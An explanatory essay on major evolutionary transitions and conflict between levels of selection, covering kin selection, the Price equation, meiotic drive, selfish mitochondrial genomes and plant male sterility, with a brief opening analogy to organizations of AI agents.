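# Major evolutionary transitions and conflict between nested levels of individuals, from cells and insect colonies to AI organizations

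## Selection at two levels, and how parts became wholes

A major evolutionary transition is a change in which individuals that once reproduced on their own become parts of a new, larger individual. Every cell in an animal's body descends from organisms that lived as single cells. Worker ants and honeybees descend from solitary insects, yet they spend their lives raising a queen's offspring instead of their own. Many of these parts can still multiply, so a part can gain in ways that harm the whole, and much of the biology of these transitions concerns what limits that conflict. Companies now run groups of AI agents in which some assign work and others do it. These agents may relate to the organization roughly as cells do to a body or workers to a colony. If so, some of the same conflicts should arise, and some of the same ways of limiting them may work.

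A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It takes a step, such as searching files or running code, receives the result, and takes another step towards completing a task. A subagent is an agent that does part of a task for a larger system of agents or an organization. Many subagents can run on the same weights at once.

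### What counts as a major transition

The subject took its present shape from Leo Buss's work of 1987, a 1995 book by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, and Richard Michod's work at the end of that decade. The philosopher Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, credits all three and finds two descriptions of a transition in the 1995 book. In the first, a transition changes how living things store and pass on information, which includes the switch from RNA to DNA and the origin of human language. In the second, entities that could replicate independently before the transition can afterwards replicate only as parts of a larger whole. Okasha would keep only the second, because a change in "how information is transmitted" is a murky idea, and because events in a narrower class are more likely to be similar enough for one theory to cover.

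*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) deals with the narrower class and sets two tests. The former individuals must depend on one another so much that they can no longer replicate outside the group. Conflict within the group must also be slight enough that a biologist can treat the group as a single individual, with adaptations that serve its own reproduction. Animals, plants and fungi pass both tests, as do honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and the higher termites. Social aphids have little conflict but fail the dependence test because their queens can breed without the soldiers. Members of *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, depend on one another but still have too much conflict. Human societies fail both tests, as do *Dictyostelium* slime moulds, whose free-living cells gather into a fruiting body when conditions turn harsh.

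In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) defines an individual as a stable, physically discrete entity whose interdependent parts coordinate towards common reproductive goals, with little conflict among them. Such an individual need not be a familiar kind of organism. The boundary is blurred, and a group can count as an individual for some traits but not others. West and colleagues give the example of the ant *Formica exsecta*, whose colonies act as one unit when foraging and removing waste, while queen and workers remain in conflict over how much to invest in offspring of each sex.

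Parts become a whole in two steps. They first form a cooperative group, which then becomes an integrated individual. During the second step, the members take on different tasks, specialize until they cannot do without each other, and communicate in ways that coordinate the group. Selection favors specialization when returns accelerate, that is, when a member that puts all its effort into one task achieves more than twice what it would with half that effort. Bourke adds a maintenance stage between the two steps, in which the group has to stay stable long enough for anything further to evolve. Biologists understand how groups form much better than what happens afterward. West and colleagues found almost no research on why parts permanently lose the ability to reproduce alone.

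Okasha warns against assuming that every cooperative group is on its way to becoming an individual. Multicellular life has arisen at least sixteen times, which might suggest a general tendency, but most lineages of bacteria and other simple cells have remained single-celled for billions of years. Intermediate levels of cooperation may be stable. The biologist Stephen Stearns has suggested that humans are "stalled" part-way through a transition from individuals to groups, but this description assumes that human groups were already on course to become individuals.

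### The conditions for selection

A level of selection is a level of organization, such as gene, cell, organism or colony, at which differences affect how many copies or offspring an entity leaves. What lets selection act at a level? Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave the answer that most later writers quote. There are three conditions:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ.
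2. Differences in reproduction: members of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

A population evolves wherever all three conditions hold, even without scarcity or genes, which people associate with Darwin. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. A correlation between parent and offspring would be enough even if it came from culture.

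Natural selection does not require life. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman's group supplied RNA molecules with raw material and a copying enzyme in a test tube, and copying errors produced variants. When the mixture contained a chemical that slowed copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

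Because the conditions for selection are so minimal, several levels can meet them at once, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. In a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, altered hereditary particles outside the nucleus displace the normal ones within a fungus, but a fungus left with only altered particles dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the altered kind, while selection among fungi favours the normal kind, and together they maintain the mixture.

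Lewontin acknowledged in 1970 that theories of selection above the individual had run far ahead of the evidence, and he found almost no direct tests of them. Okasha identifies a different gap in Lewontin's account, which took the nesting of cells in organisms and organisms in groups as given and asked only where selection could act within it. The earliest living things had no such nesting, so evolution must have produced the levels, and research on major transitions tries to explain how.

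### Relatedness and conflict

A part that stops reproducing leaves no offspring of its own, so genes that make it helpful need some other route into the next generation. W. D. Hamilton supplied one in 1964. Relatives carry many of the same genes, and relatedness, written *r*, measures how much more likely two parties are to share a gene than two random members of the population. It is 1 between members of a clone, 1/2 between full siblings, and 0 between unrelated individuals. By Hamilton's rule, altruism spreads when

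*rB* > *C*

where *C* is the number of offspring the altruist gives up and *B* the number that the recipient gains.

The condition is slightly different for a young insect that could either help its mother or breed, because it is related to the young it would raise either way. Helping spreads when *B* times the insect's relatedness to its siblings exceeds *C* times its relatedness to its offspring. If the mother has mated with one male for life, both relatedness values are 1/2 and cancel, so the insect leaves the most copies of its genes by doing whichever produces more young. If she has mated with several males, many of the siblings are half-siblings with a relatedness of 1/4, and helping to raise those is favored only when *B* is more than twice *C*.

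Altruism can spread despite low relatedness if the benefit is large enough, but conflict can remain. A helper among half-siblings doubles its genetic return each time it replaces one of them with an offspring of its own, whereas a helper among full siblings gains nothing from the swap. This is why West and colleagues argue that a larger benefit can explain cooperation but cannot make up for low relatedness in a major transition. Consistent with this, permanent multicellularity and eusociality (social living with a distinct worker caste) have evolved only where groups were clones or where offspring stayed to help a mother who had mated with one male or reproduced asexually.

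Even under monogamy, a mother can gain from help that goes against the helper's genetic interest. She has a relatedness of 1/2 to her own offspring and only 1/4 to her grandchildren, so she gains whenever *B* is more than half of *C*. If a helper raises three extra siblings but gives up four offspring, the mother's genes gain and the helper's lose. In a clone, every relatedness is 1, so this conflict disappears. West and colleagues set the conflict aside, reasoning that workers effectively control large colonies, but researchers disagree about whether conflicts of this kind mattered when insect societies first evolved.

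Two parties in a group, such as mother and helper, are in potential conflict when their reproductive interests differ. A party's interests here are whatever would leave the most copies of its genes, and the term doesn't imply desire. Potential conflict becomes actual when it affects behaviour or growth, as in a fight between nestmates or a tumour, but often it never does. Bourke's example is ants, bees and wasps whose queen has mated several times. A worker's genes would gain if she favoured full sisters over half-sisters when rearing new queens, but workers cannot tell the two apart within the colony, so they don't favour either.

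Bourke also distinguishes conflict from trade-offs. A body has to divide its resources between staying alive and reproducing, but its cells don't conflict over this because they are clones, so the same division is best for all of them.

Conflict suppression is any arrangement that prevents actual conflict or reduces the harm it does to the whole. It includes both the ignorance of those workers and active measures such as policing, in which members of a group stop each other from reproducing. Two agents have a goal conflict when they are trying to do incompatible things, whether or not either is under natural selection. An AI subagent could therefore have a goal conflict with its organization even if it leaves no copies of anything.

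Hamilton's rule explains much more about unions of relatives than about unions of unrelated partners. In 1997, David Queller named these two kinds of union fraternal and egalitarian transitions. A fraternal transition unites relatives, such as the cells of one body or the members of an insect colony. An egalitarian transition unites unrelated partners, such as a host cell and the ancestor of its mitochondria, the compartments that now supply most animal and plant cells with energy. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* illustrates the union of unrelated partners with a more recent example, *Buchnera*, the bacteria that live inside aphids.

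Among relatives, one party can stop reproducing altogether, because the other passes on the same genes. Between a host and its bacteria, *r* is zero, so the left side of Hamilton's rule is zero too, and each partner has to gain through its own descendants. Their interests can align if the bacteria pass only from a host to that host's offspring, because the bacteria can then multiply in the long run only when the host does. Relatedness still matters, but only among the bacteria inside a single host. If several strains live there, or if bacteria can jump to new hosts, a strain that does less for the host may outgrow the others.

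The order of events also differs. Relatives start out alike and divide the labour only after the group has formed, while partners from different species already differ in their abilities when they join.

### The Price equation and two groups of ten

Selection inside groups and selection between groups can pull in opposite directions, as they do in *Aspergillus*, and it helps to have a way of adding them up. George Price published one in the early 1970s. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from bookkeeping alone. Let *p* be 1 for an individual with some trait and 0 for one without, and let *w* be the number of offspring it leaves. If offspring copy their parents exactly, the share of the trait among the offspring is the average of *w* × *p* divided by the average of *w*. Subtract the old share, multiply through by mean fitness, and what remains on the right is the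 covariance of fitness and trait, a measure of how far the two go up and down together:

mean fitness × change in share = Cov(*w*, *p*)

A standard rule of statistics splits any covariance over a grouped population into a part between groups and a part within them. With *W* for the average fitness in a group and *P* for the share of the trait there, the two-level version is

mean fitness × change in share = Cov(*W*, *P*) + average over groups of Cov(*w*, *p*)

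If offspring differ systematically from their parents, a further term records the difference. It is zero in what follows.

In this example, two groups have ten individuals each. Eight cooperate in group A and two in group B. Each individual's fitness is 2, plus 4 times the share of cooperators in its group, minus 1 if it cooperates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators before | 0.80 | 0.20 |
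| Fitness of a cooperator | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Fitness of a non-cooperator | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Average fitness | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Offspring: cooperators, non-cooperators | 33.6, 10.4 | 3.6, 22.4 |
| Share of cooperators after | 0.76 | 0.14 |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups. Yet 37.2 of the 70 offspring are cooperators, so their overall share rises from 0.50 to about 0.53, because Group A was rich in cooperators and produced far more offspring. In Price's terms, the covariance between groups is +0.27 and the average covariance within them is −0.16. Their sum is 0.11, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 3.5 gives the rise of 0.03.

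The outcome depends on how the same twenty individuals are grouped. In the next table, the fitness formula and the overall share of one half stay the same, and only the grouping changes.

| Shares in the two groups | Between groups | Within groups | Overall share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | +0.27 | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | +0.75 | 0 | 0.71 |

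Selection cannot act between groups that are identical, and cooperation then falls. Selection within a group also needs variation, so it stops when all the members are the same. A new group is nearly uniform if it starts from one founder or very few. Biologists call this stage a bottleneck, and most animals pass through it as a fertilized egg.

The middle case also looks better for cooperators over one generation than over many. If groups A and B keep growing without mixing or founding new groups, the overall share of cooperators rises to about 0.58 in the third generation and then falls, because by then nearly everyone lives in group A, where the share of non-cooperators keeps rising. In this model, cooperation lasts only if some process keeps creating groups with different shares of cooperators.

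Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The average cooperator is in a group with 68 per cent cooperators, and the average non-cooperator is in one with 32 per cent. *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops* calls the difference, 0.36, whole-group relatedness, *R*, because this measure counts the individual as a member of its own group. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* rearranges the terms of Hamilton's rule into a between-group part, (*b* − *c*)*R*, and a within-group part, −*c*(1 − *R*). With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, these are 1.08 and −0.64. Multiplying each by the overall variance of the trait, 0.25, gives the earlier values of +0.27 and −0.16.

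These are not quite Hamilton's *b* and *c*, because a cooperator gets back a tenth of what it contributes. If we count only the other nine members as recipients, the cost is 0.6, the benefit is 3.6, the relatedness is 0.289, and *rb* − *c* is still 0.44.

Gardner takes this kind of agreement to show that the decades of argument between supporters of kin selection and supporters of group selection were largely over nothing. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, most biologists accept that the two are formally equivalent, though the number of dissenters has grown. Okasha accepts the equivalence for many models but doubts that it settles much, because two correct ways of computing a change may differ in how well they describe its causes.

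Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, illustrate this doubt with herds of deer in which only an individual's own speed affects its survival. Herds that happen to contain more fast deer do better. Suppose that 80 per cent of the deer in one herd and 20 per cent in another are fast, and that each fast deer leaves four offspring and each slow one three. The Price equation then assigns 0.09 of the total selection of 0.25 to selection between groups, although the herd a deer belongs to has no effect on how many offspring it leaves. Shelton and Michod call such collections pseudo-groups.

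A rival method, contextual analysis, avoids the mistake by estimating separately how fitness depends on an individual's own trait and on the make-up of its group. For the deer, it shows no group effect. For groups A and B, it splits the same total change of 0.11 into +0.36 from the group and −0.25 from the individual, where Price's terms were +0.27 and −0.16. Its weakness is that it indicates group selection even when every group produces exactly the same number of offspring. The total change is therefore a fact about the population, but the size of "group selection" depends partly on the method. Anyone who quotes such a figure for a real system should also explain what the members of a group do to each other.

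The equation is an identity that holds for any two generations, so it can't forecast anything by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team, and Gardner replies that someone learning the game needs to be told exactly that. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, makes the criticism more useful by showing that there are many Price-like equations, one for each statistical model of how traits affect fitness, and that all of them always balance. In one of his simulations, fitness depended on the square of a trait. The standard equation, which fits a straight line, still balanced, but it gave a linear effect of 0.984 when the true one was zero. Likewise, the *b* and *c* in Hamilton's rule are meaningful only if the model behind them suits the case. They are reliable in the two groups of ten, where fitness was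 linear by construction, but would be less reliable if cooperation brought benefits only once most of a group took part.

### Two meanings of group selection

The averages 4.4 and 2.6 measure a group's success by the members it produces, but one could instead count the new groups it produces. John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler drew this distinction in 1988, according to Michod's *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, and the two senses are known as multilevel selection 1 and multilevel selection 2, respectively. If every ten offspring of groups A and B founded a new group, both measures would give the same figures, with 4.4 new groups against 2.6. In animals, the two measures differ. A whale has vastly more cells than a mouse, but its fitness is measured by the number of calves it has. A tumour adds cells to the whale and may well reduce that number.

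Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection and the Major Transitions in Evolution*, applied the distinction to transitions. A common description since then is that a transition begins with selection of the first sort and ends with selection of the second. Early on, the fitness of a group of cells is the average fitness of its cells. This stops being true once the group has evolved features such as a germ line, the set of cells reserved for reproduction.

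Shelton and Michod propose to track the change by asking what fitness a cell would have if it left the group. This counterfactual fitness can fall to zero over a transition while the cell's fitness inside the group stays high, as with a liver cell. The measure also treats the mutual dependence that West and colleagues require as a quantity that can increase gradually.

Some dispute that these are two separate processes. Bourrat (2015), in *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, objects that Okasha's argument measures the fitness of parts and wholes over different periods, and that once the periods match, the two levels are only two descriptions of the same events. *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation* (2023) similarly argues that the equation for counting groups already contains the one for counting members.

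They may be right about the metaphysics, but the choice of count still matters to what a group can become, because of Lewontin's requirement of heredity. Groups A and B differ, and one outgrows the other. But until they produce new groups that resemble them, the groups have no parents or offspring and cannot accumulate adaptations of their own.

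## Genes and mitochondria inside cells

Cells produce offspring that resemble them, so selection among cells can build adaptations. But a cell also contains genes and mitochondria that copy themselves, and these can compete with one another in ways that harm the cell. In *Selfish genetic elements*, Ågren and Clark (2018) use "selfish" only to mean that a stretch of DNA can increase its own transmission at the expense of other genes in the genome, even if the organism gains nothing or is harmed.

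Conflict of this kind is probably as old as cells. *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) describes a computer model of simple compartments, forerunners of cells, containing replicating molecules. Some molecules help their compartment reproduce, and others only use up its resources. When the molecules could replicate many times between divisions, fast-copying parasites multiplied, their compartments died out, and compartments with no such molecules took over. When the molecules replicated once per division, compartments with helpful molecules outcompeted the others. Chance also played a part, because compartments split their contents at random when they divided, and a few new ones received only helpful molecules.

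The chromosomes in a modern cell's nucleus also replicate once per division, which keeps any one chromosome from being copied more often than the others. Transposons get around this by inserting extra copies of themselves into the chromosomes, and animals silence many of them with small RNA molecules. Otherwise, a chromosome can gain an advantage over others mainly when the body makes sperm or eggs, each of which receives only half of the chromosomes. Mitochondrial DNA can replicate at any time, so one version can outnumber another before the organism reproduces.

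### How a gene reaches more than half of the offspring

Most animals carry their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that leads to sperm and eggs, separates the members of each pair, so a gene on only one of them normally reaches half of the offspring. A gene that reaches more than half is called a meiotic driver.

Segregation Distorter, or SD, is a group of genes on the second chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. A male with one SD chromosome and one normal chromosome begins by making equal numbers of sperm cells with each. Most of the cells with the normal chromosome then fail to mature, so 95 per cent or more of his offspring inherit SD. The damage comes from a shortened copy of a gene whose protein helps to move molecules into and out of the nucleus. The shortened protein builds up inside the nucleus, and sperm cells then cannot pack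 their DNA properly if their second chromosome has a long run of repeated DNA called Responder. SD chromosomes have few of these repeats, so the sperm that carry them survive. SD therefore needs both the shortened gene and, close to it on the chromosome, a Responder with few repeats. SD has no such effect in females.

The *t* haplotype, a block of genes that covers about a third of chromosome 17 in some house mice, also drives only in males. Some of its genes make all of the male's sperm swim poorly, and another gene restores swimming in the sperm that carry the haplotype.

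To see how a harmful driver can spread, let *k* be the share of a carrier's offspring that inherit it, and let carriers leave 1 − *c* times as many offspring as other individuals. While the driver is rare, nearly every carrier has just one copy. An ordinary gene in the same position would reach half of the offspring, so in each generation the driver's share of the population multiplies by about

2*k*(1 − *c*)

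and the driver spreads if this is more than 1. With *k* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.2, it is 1.52. The next table follows such a driver from a starting share of 1 per cent, assuming that it drives in both sexes and that two copies do no more harm than one.

| Generation | Driver's share of all copies of the gene | Average number of offspring, relative to a population without the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.00 |
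| 5 | 8% | 0.97 |
| 10 | 56% | 0.84 |
| 13 | 98% | 0.80 |

By the thirteenth generation, almost everyone has two copies of the driver. It now gains almost nothing, because few rival copies are left to displace, but the population still suffers the full harm. The arithmetic is similar to that of the two groups of ten, with each individual's pair of chromosomes as a group. The driver does better than its partner chromosome inside each carrier of a single copy, even though carriers do worse than non-carriers.

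At this strength of drive, the gene could spread even if it reduced its carriers' offspring by 47 per cent. For a gene that drives only in males, as SD does, the transmission rate is the average of 0.95 in males and 0.5 in females, so the limit drops to 31 per cent.

Some drivers never take over because two copies do far more harm than one. Many *t* haplotypes kill embryos that inherit two copies, and others make males with two copies sterile. If a *t* haplotype passed to 95 per cent of a carrier male's offspring, killed every embryo with two copies and did no other harm, 77 per cent of adult mice would eventually carry it. Surveys of wild mice usually find far fewer carriers. Lewontin proposed in the early 1960s that selection among groups explained the gap, since a small breeding group dies out if all its males happen to be sterile. Later experiments found another disadvantage for *t* carriers,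 whose sperm compete poorly when a female mates with several males.

### The parliament of genes

Egbert Leigh pointed out in 1971 that a driver benefits only itself and its close neighbours on the chromosome, which are inherited with it. The rest of the genome shares the harm to the organism but is not transmitted more often. A mutation there that silences the driver can therefore spread, and one is likely to arise because the rest of the genome is so much larger. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament, in which a majority can outvote a small faction.

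Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, worked out when this should happen. Their model covers what they call trait distorters, genes that gain by shifting a trait of the organism away from the value that would give it the most offspring. For example, a driving X chromosome kills sperm that carry a Y, so the male fathers mostly daughters, all of whom inherit the X. He also has fewer working sperm. In a population short of males, a son leaves more offspring on average than a daughter, so most of the father's other genes would do better if he had more sons.

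A distorter spreads under the same condition as the driver in the table. Suppose that it has already spread to everyone, at a cost *c*, and that a suppressor on another chromosome switches it off at a cost *s*. Individuals with the suppressor pay *s* instead of *c*, so the suppressor spreads whenever

*s* < *c*

and while rare it multiplies by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *c*) in each generation. If the distorter costs 20 per cent of offspring and the suppressor 1 per cent, that is a factor of 1.24. Suppressors may well be this cheap. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, one called *Nmy* works by destroying the RNA that a sex-ratio distorter called *Dox* produces, which probably costs the fly very little.

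The distorter's fate then depends on when the suppressor acts. If it acts only when the distorter is present, suppression lowers the fitness of the distorter's carriers while the distorter gains no advantage in transmission, so the distorter disappears. If the suppressor is always active, it spreads to every individual, and the silenced distorter can remain in the population indefinitely because it no longer has any effect.

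Weak distorters go unsuppressed because suppressing them would reduce fitness more than tolerating them does, but they are unlikely to stay weak. A mutant that distorts the trait a little more reaches more offspring than the original version, and replaces it as long as the extra transmission outweighs the extra harm. Scott and West simulated 2,000 individuals in which a distorter of maximum strength reduced its carrier's offspring by half and full suppression reduced them by a tenth. Distorters and suppressors both grew stronger at first, and then the distorters vanished.

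New distorters keep arising, however, and each one has a free run until a mutation produces a suppressor for it. Let θ be the fraction of the genome that would gain from distorting a trait in a given direction. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, and distorters appear one at a time, the trait is distorted for a share of evolutionary time of roughly

θ / (1 − θ)

Genome size and the overall mutation rate cancel out because they speed up both sides equally. In human females, the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus, which would gain from an excess of daughters, make up about 4 per cent of the genome, so the formula gives about 4 per cent of the time. For the Y chromosome of *D. melanogaster*, the figure is 0.1 per cent. The result gets worse as the faction grows. When θ is near a half, several distorters are often present at once, and those that need suppressors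 specific to them can do more damage than the formula predicts.

Evidence from sex-ratio distorters fits the model fairly well. In most species with a driving X, researchers have found suppressors on the Y and on the non-sex chromosomes. Populations of *D. simulans* with stronger distorters also have stronger suppression. A suppressor of another kind of sex-ratio distorter went from rare to universal in one population in about five generations. Crosses between fruit-fly species can produce broods with far too many of one sex, even though both parent species have normal broods. This happens because the cross separates a distorter from its suppressor, which shows that the distorter was already present.

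The model leaves out drivers such as SD, which gain without changing a trait. SD kills rival sperm directly, and any other harm it does to the fly is as bad for SD as for the rest of the genome. Scott and West expect selection across the whole genome to reduce that harm, but they do not model this selection. They also claim only that little distortion is the most common outcome. According to *Ancient gene drives* (2019), most drivers either take over a population or disappear once suppressors evolve, but a few have persisted at stable frequencies, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years. Leigh's majority usually prevails over a given driver, but this may take a long time, and the next driver requires a new suppressor.

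### Defective mitochondria that out-copy normal ones

Mitochondria descend from bacteria that joined a host cell in an egalitarian transition, and they still have their own small genome. It encodes parts of the machinery for respiration, which uses oxygen to release energy from food. According to *Friend turned foe* (2024), a cell can have from one to hundreds of thousands of mitochondria, each with several copies of the genome. These copies form a population inside the cell. They vary, replicate, and pass on their mutations, so selection can act among them.

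A mitochondrial genome that has lost the genes for respiration can still outcompete normal genomes in the same cell. The mitochondria in a cell share much of what they produce, so when respiration falters, the normal genomes can suffer as much as the defective one. Success then depends on how fast each genome is copied, and a defective genome may be copied faster because it is shorter or has more of the sequences where copying starts. The cell may also respond to poor respiration by making more mitochondria, including defective ones.

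Baker's yeast is good for studying this because it can live without respiration by fermenting sugar. Cells that cannot respire grow slowly and form small colonies, so biologists call them petites. *A positive role for yeast extrachromosomal rDNA circles?* (2012) reports that petites arise at a rate of about 1 per cent, though they appear to be rare in nature because normal cells outcompete them when oxygen is available.

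In 2002, three biologists used yeast to set selection inside cells against selection among them. They built strains whose cells contained both normal mitochondrial genomes and genomes with mutations that destroy respiration, then grew the strains in populations of different effective sizes. In large populations, cells that respire well reliably outgrow the others. In very small ones, chance has more influence on which cells leave descendants, so selection among cells is weaker, while competition between genomes inside each cell continues. The inability to respire evolved only in the small populations. As a control, the researchers followed mitochondrial mutations that give resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol, and found no trend in their frequency at any population size. Chance alone would not favour one kind of mutation over the other, so the difference suggests that the defective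 genomes have a copying advantage.

The same pattern appears in animals. Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues (2015), in *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large, Experimental Populations*, kept six natural strains of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis briggsae* in populations of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for up to 50 generations. Mitochondrial genomes missing a segment spread in the small populations but not in the large ones.

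### Measuring both levels in one worm

In *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020) measured selection within and among individuals separately. They used a related roundworm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with a mitochondrial genome that lacks all or part of 11 genes, four of which code for proteins. Worms that carry this genome also have normal copies, but they respire less, develop more slowly and have fewer offspring than worms without it.

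To isolate selection within individual worms, the researchers kept 30 families apart so that no family could outbreed another. They measured the share of defective genome copies in each parent and in three of its offspring at each of three stages of life. The share fell between parent and embryo, which suggests that some process in the mother's reproductive tissue removes defective copies. It then rose as the offspring grew, and by adulthood it was higher on average than in the parents. The defective copies' advantage shrank as they became more common, and faded when their share reached about 75 to 80 per cent.

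To measure selection among worms, the researchers put roughly equal numbers of normal worms and carriers of the defective genome on the same plates, about 500 in all. They moved a sample of 500 to fresh food every three days for ten generations. Eight other lines contained only carriers. The proportion of carriers fell in all eight mixed lines, and the defective genome declined with it. In the carrier-only lines, the share of defective copies stayed near 60 per cent. Because the two sets of lines differed only in whether normal worms were present, dividing one result by the other removes the effect of changes inside the worms and leaves the effect of competition among them.

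Gitschlag and colleagues propose that the two kinds of selection balance when around 60 per cent of a worm's mitochondrial genomes are defective. Their competition experiment supports only part of this, because it compared carriers with worms that had no defective copies, and the defective genome steadily declined. A balance among carriers requires that worms with more defective copies leave fewer offspring than worms with fewer. The evidence for that is mixed. Worms with a larger share of defective copies developed more slowly, but among 48 carriers the researchers found no significant relation between that share and fertility.

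The defective genome became more common as worms grew up on a diet of killed bacteria, but not when the researchers diluted the same food a hundredfold. Well-fed worms make more mitochondrial DNA, which gives the defective genome more opportunity to multiply. But plentiful food was not enough without DAF-16, a protein that switches on genes for coping with stress. Among worms with DAF-16, scarce food did not significantly change how fast normal worms outcompeted carriers of the defective genome. Without the protein, carriers lost faster when food was scarce. DAF-16 helps worms survive hunger, and this appears to weaken selection among worms against the defective genome.

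A defective genome can also keep evolving while it spreads. In *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson (2024) studied a mitochondrial genome with a deletion. It reached 90 per cent of the copies inside cells and picked up three further mutations during the experiment. It arose in a line where selection among worms was very weak. Worms carrying the same deletion vanished within a few generations when they competed with normal worms.

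### How cells remove defective genomes

The drop between parent and embryo in *C. elegans* is one sign that cells can act against defective mitochondria. Another is that deleting a gene that helps cells break down damaged mitochondria tends to raise the share of defective copies. Breaking down damaged mitochondria resembles policing, but it works only if a cell can distinguish the mitochondria that contain defective genomes, which is hard when mitochondria fuse and mix their contents.

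*Local mitochondrial physiology defined by mtDNA quality guides purifying selection*, published in January 2026, considers how yeast cells might select against defective mitochondrial DNA. A defective genome may weaken the voltage across the membrane of its own part of the mitochondrial network, which would keep out the proteins needed to copy DNA and stop the genome from replicating. Another possibility is that a protein that helps move mitochondria into a growing bud preferentially takes those that work well, so the new cell starts with better ones. Both depend on the harm staying close to the genome that causes it. The mechanism remains unsettled, and yeast lacks two of the proteins that seem to be involved in fruit flies.

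Removal of mutant mitochondria can fail altogether in ageing tissue. *Selection promotes age-dependent degeneration of the mitochondrial genome* (2024) reports mitochondrial DNA sequences from single liver cells of mice and humans. The researchers had expected cells to destroy mitochondria with harmful mutations, and badly affected cells to die. Instead, they found two processes that made mutant genomes build up faster with age than mutation and chance alone would. Mitochondrial genomes in the liver are not passed to offspring, so any advantage they gain there ends when the animal dies.

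Inherited cases also occur outside the laboratory. *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast* (2025) gives the example of common starlings in Australia, which have two versions of the mitochondrial genome. One has a moderate advantage inside cells but lowers the bird's fitness.

### Inheritance from one parent

Most animals and plants inherit their mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother. In mammals, the egg destroys the few mitochondria that enter with the sperm. Bourke counts conflicts over mitochondrial inheritance, transposons and meiotic drive among those that evolution had brought under control before multicellular life began.

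The formula for drivers shows why inheriting mitochondria from only one parent helps. Suppose that both parents passed on mitochondria and that a defective genome took over completely in every offspring that received it. A carrier would then transmit it to all of its offspring, even with a normal mate. With *k* = 1, the genome would multiply by 2(1 − *c*) in each generation, so it would spread unless it reduced carriers' number of offspring by at least half. If only mothers transmit mitochondria, fathers cannot pass on a defective genome. A carrier's daughters all inherit it, but she has only 1 − *c* times as many daughters as a normal female, so the genome declines if it reduces her number of offspring at all.

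Yeast comes close to the first case, because both parents contribute mitochondria when two cells mate. In crosses with normal cells, some petite genomes can reach 100 per cent of the offspring. Biologists have usually explained yeast's survival by saying that it mates with close relatives, which seldom brings different genomes together. More recently, however, researchers have found considerable mating between unrelated strains.

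Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent doesn't stop a new mutant mitochondrial genome from out-copying the others within a single family line. The worms in the 2020 experiments received their mitochondria only from the parent that produced the egg, yet the defective genome made up most of the copies in many of them.

### Male sterility in plants

One-parent inheritance also creates a conflict. A male's mitochondria are not passed on, because his offspring get theirs from their mother. Selection on mitochondria therefore does not remove a mitochondrial mutation that harms only males, and a mutation that reduces male reproduction but increases female reproduction can spread.

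Many flowering plants produce both seeds and pollen, and in some of them a mitochondrial gene stops the pollen from developing. Biologists call this cytoplasmic male sterility because mitochondria lie in the cytoplasm, outside the nucleus. Suppose a plant normally makes 100 seeds and fathers another 100 on other plants, but if it makes no pollen, it can use the freed resources to make 120 seeds. The numbers below show how many seeds inherit the plant's mitochondrial genome and how many inherit a nuclear gene of which the plant has one copy.

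| | Normal plant | Male-sterile plant |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that inherit its mitochondria | 100 | 120 |
| Seeds that inherit the nuclear gene | 50 from its own seeds + 50 through pollen = 100 | 60 from its own seeds |

If a male-sterile plant makes 20 per cent more seeds, its mitochondria, which are inherited only through seeds, gain 20 per cent in transmission, while a nuclear gene loses 40 per cent because it is no longer passed on through pollen as well. Male sterility would benefit the nuclear gene only if the plant made more than twice as many seeds, whereas any increase benefits the mitochondria.

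Nuclear genes that restore pollen can therefore spread, and plants have many of them. Most encode proteins that attach to the RNA from the mitochondrial sterility gene and block or destroy it, much as *Nmy* acts on *Dox*. A restorer has the greatest advantage when male-sterile plants are common, because pollen is then scarce and each plant that makes it fathers more seeds. As the restorer spreads, the sterility gene loses its effect, until a new sterility gene appears that the restorer cannot block. If restorers harm the plant in other ways, they can also become rarer once there is little sterility left to correct, and then male-sterile plants return. Wild thyme is one of many species in which male-sterile plants grow alongside plants with working pollen.

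Plant breeders use both sides of this conflict to produce hybrid seed of crops such as rice and sunflower. They grow a male-sterile line next to a line with a restorer gene. The male-sterile plants cannot pollinate themselves, so all their seeds are hybrids. The restorer gene allows the plants grown from those seeds to make working pollen.

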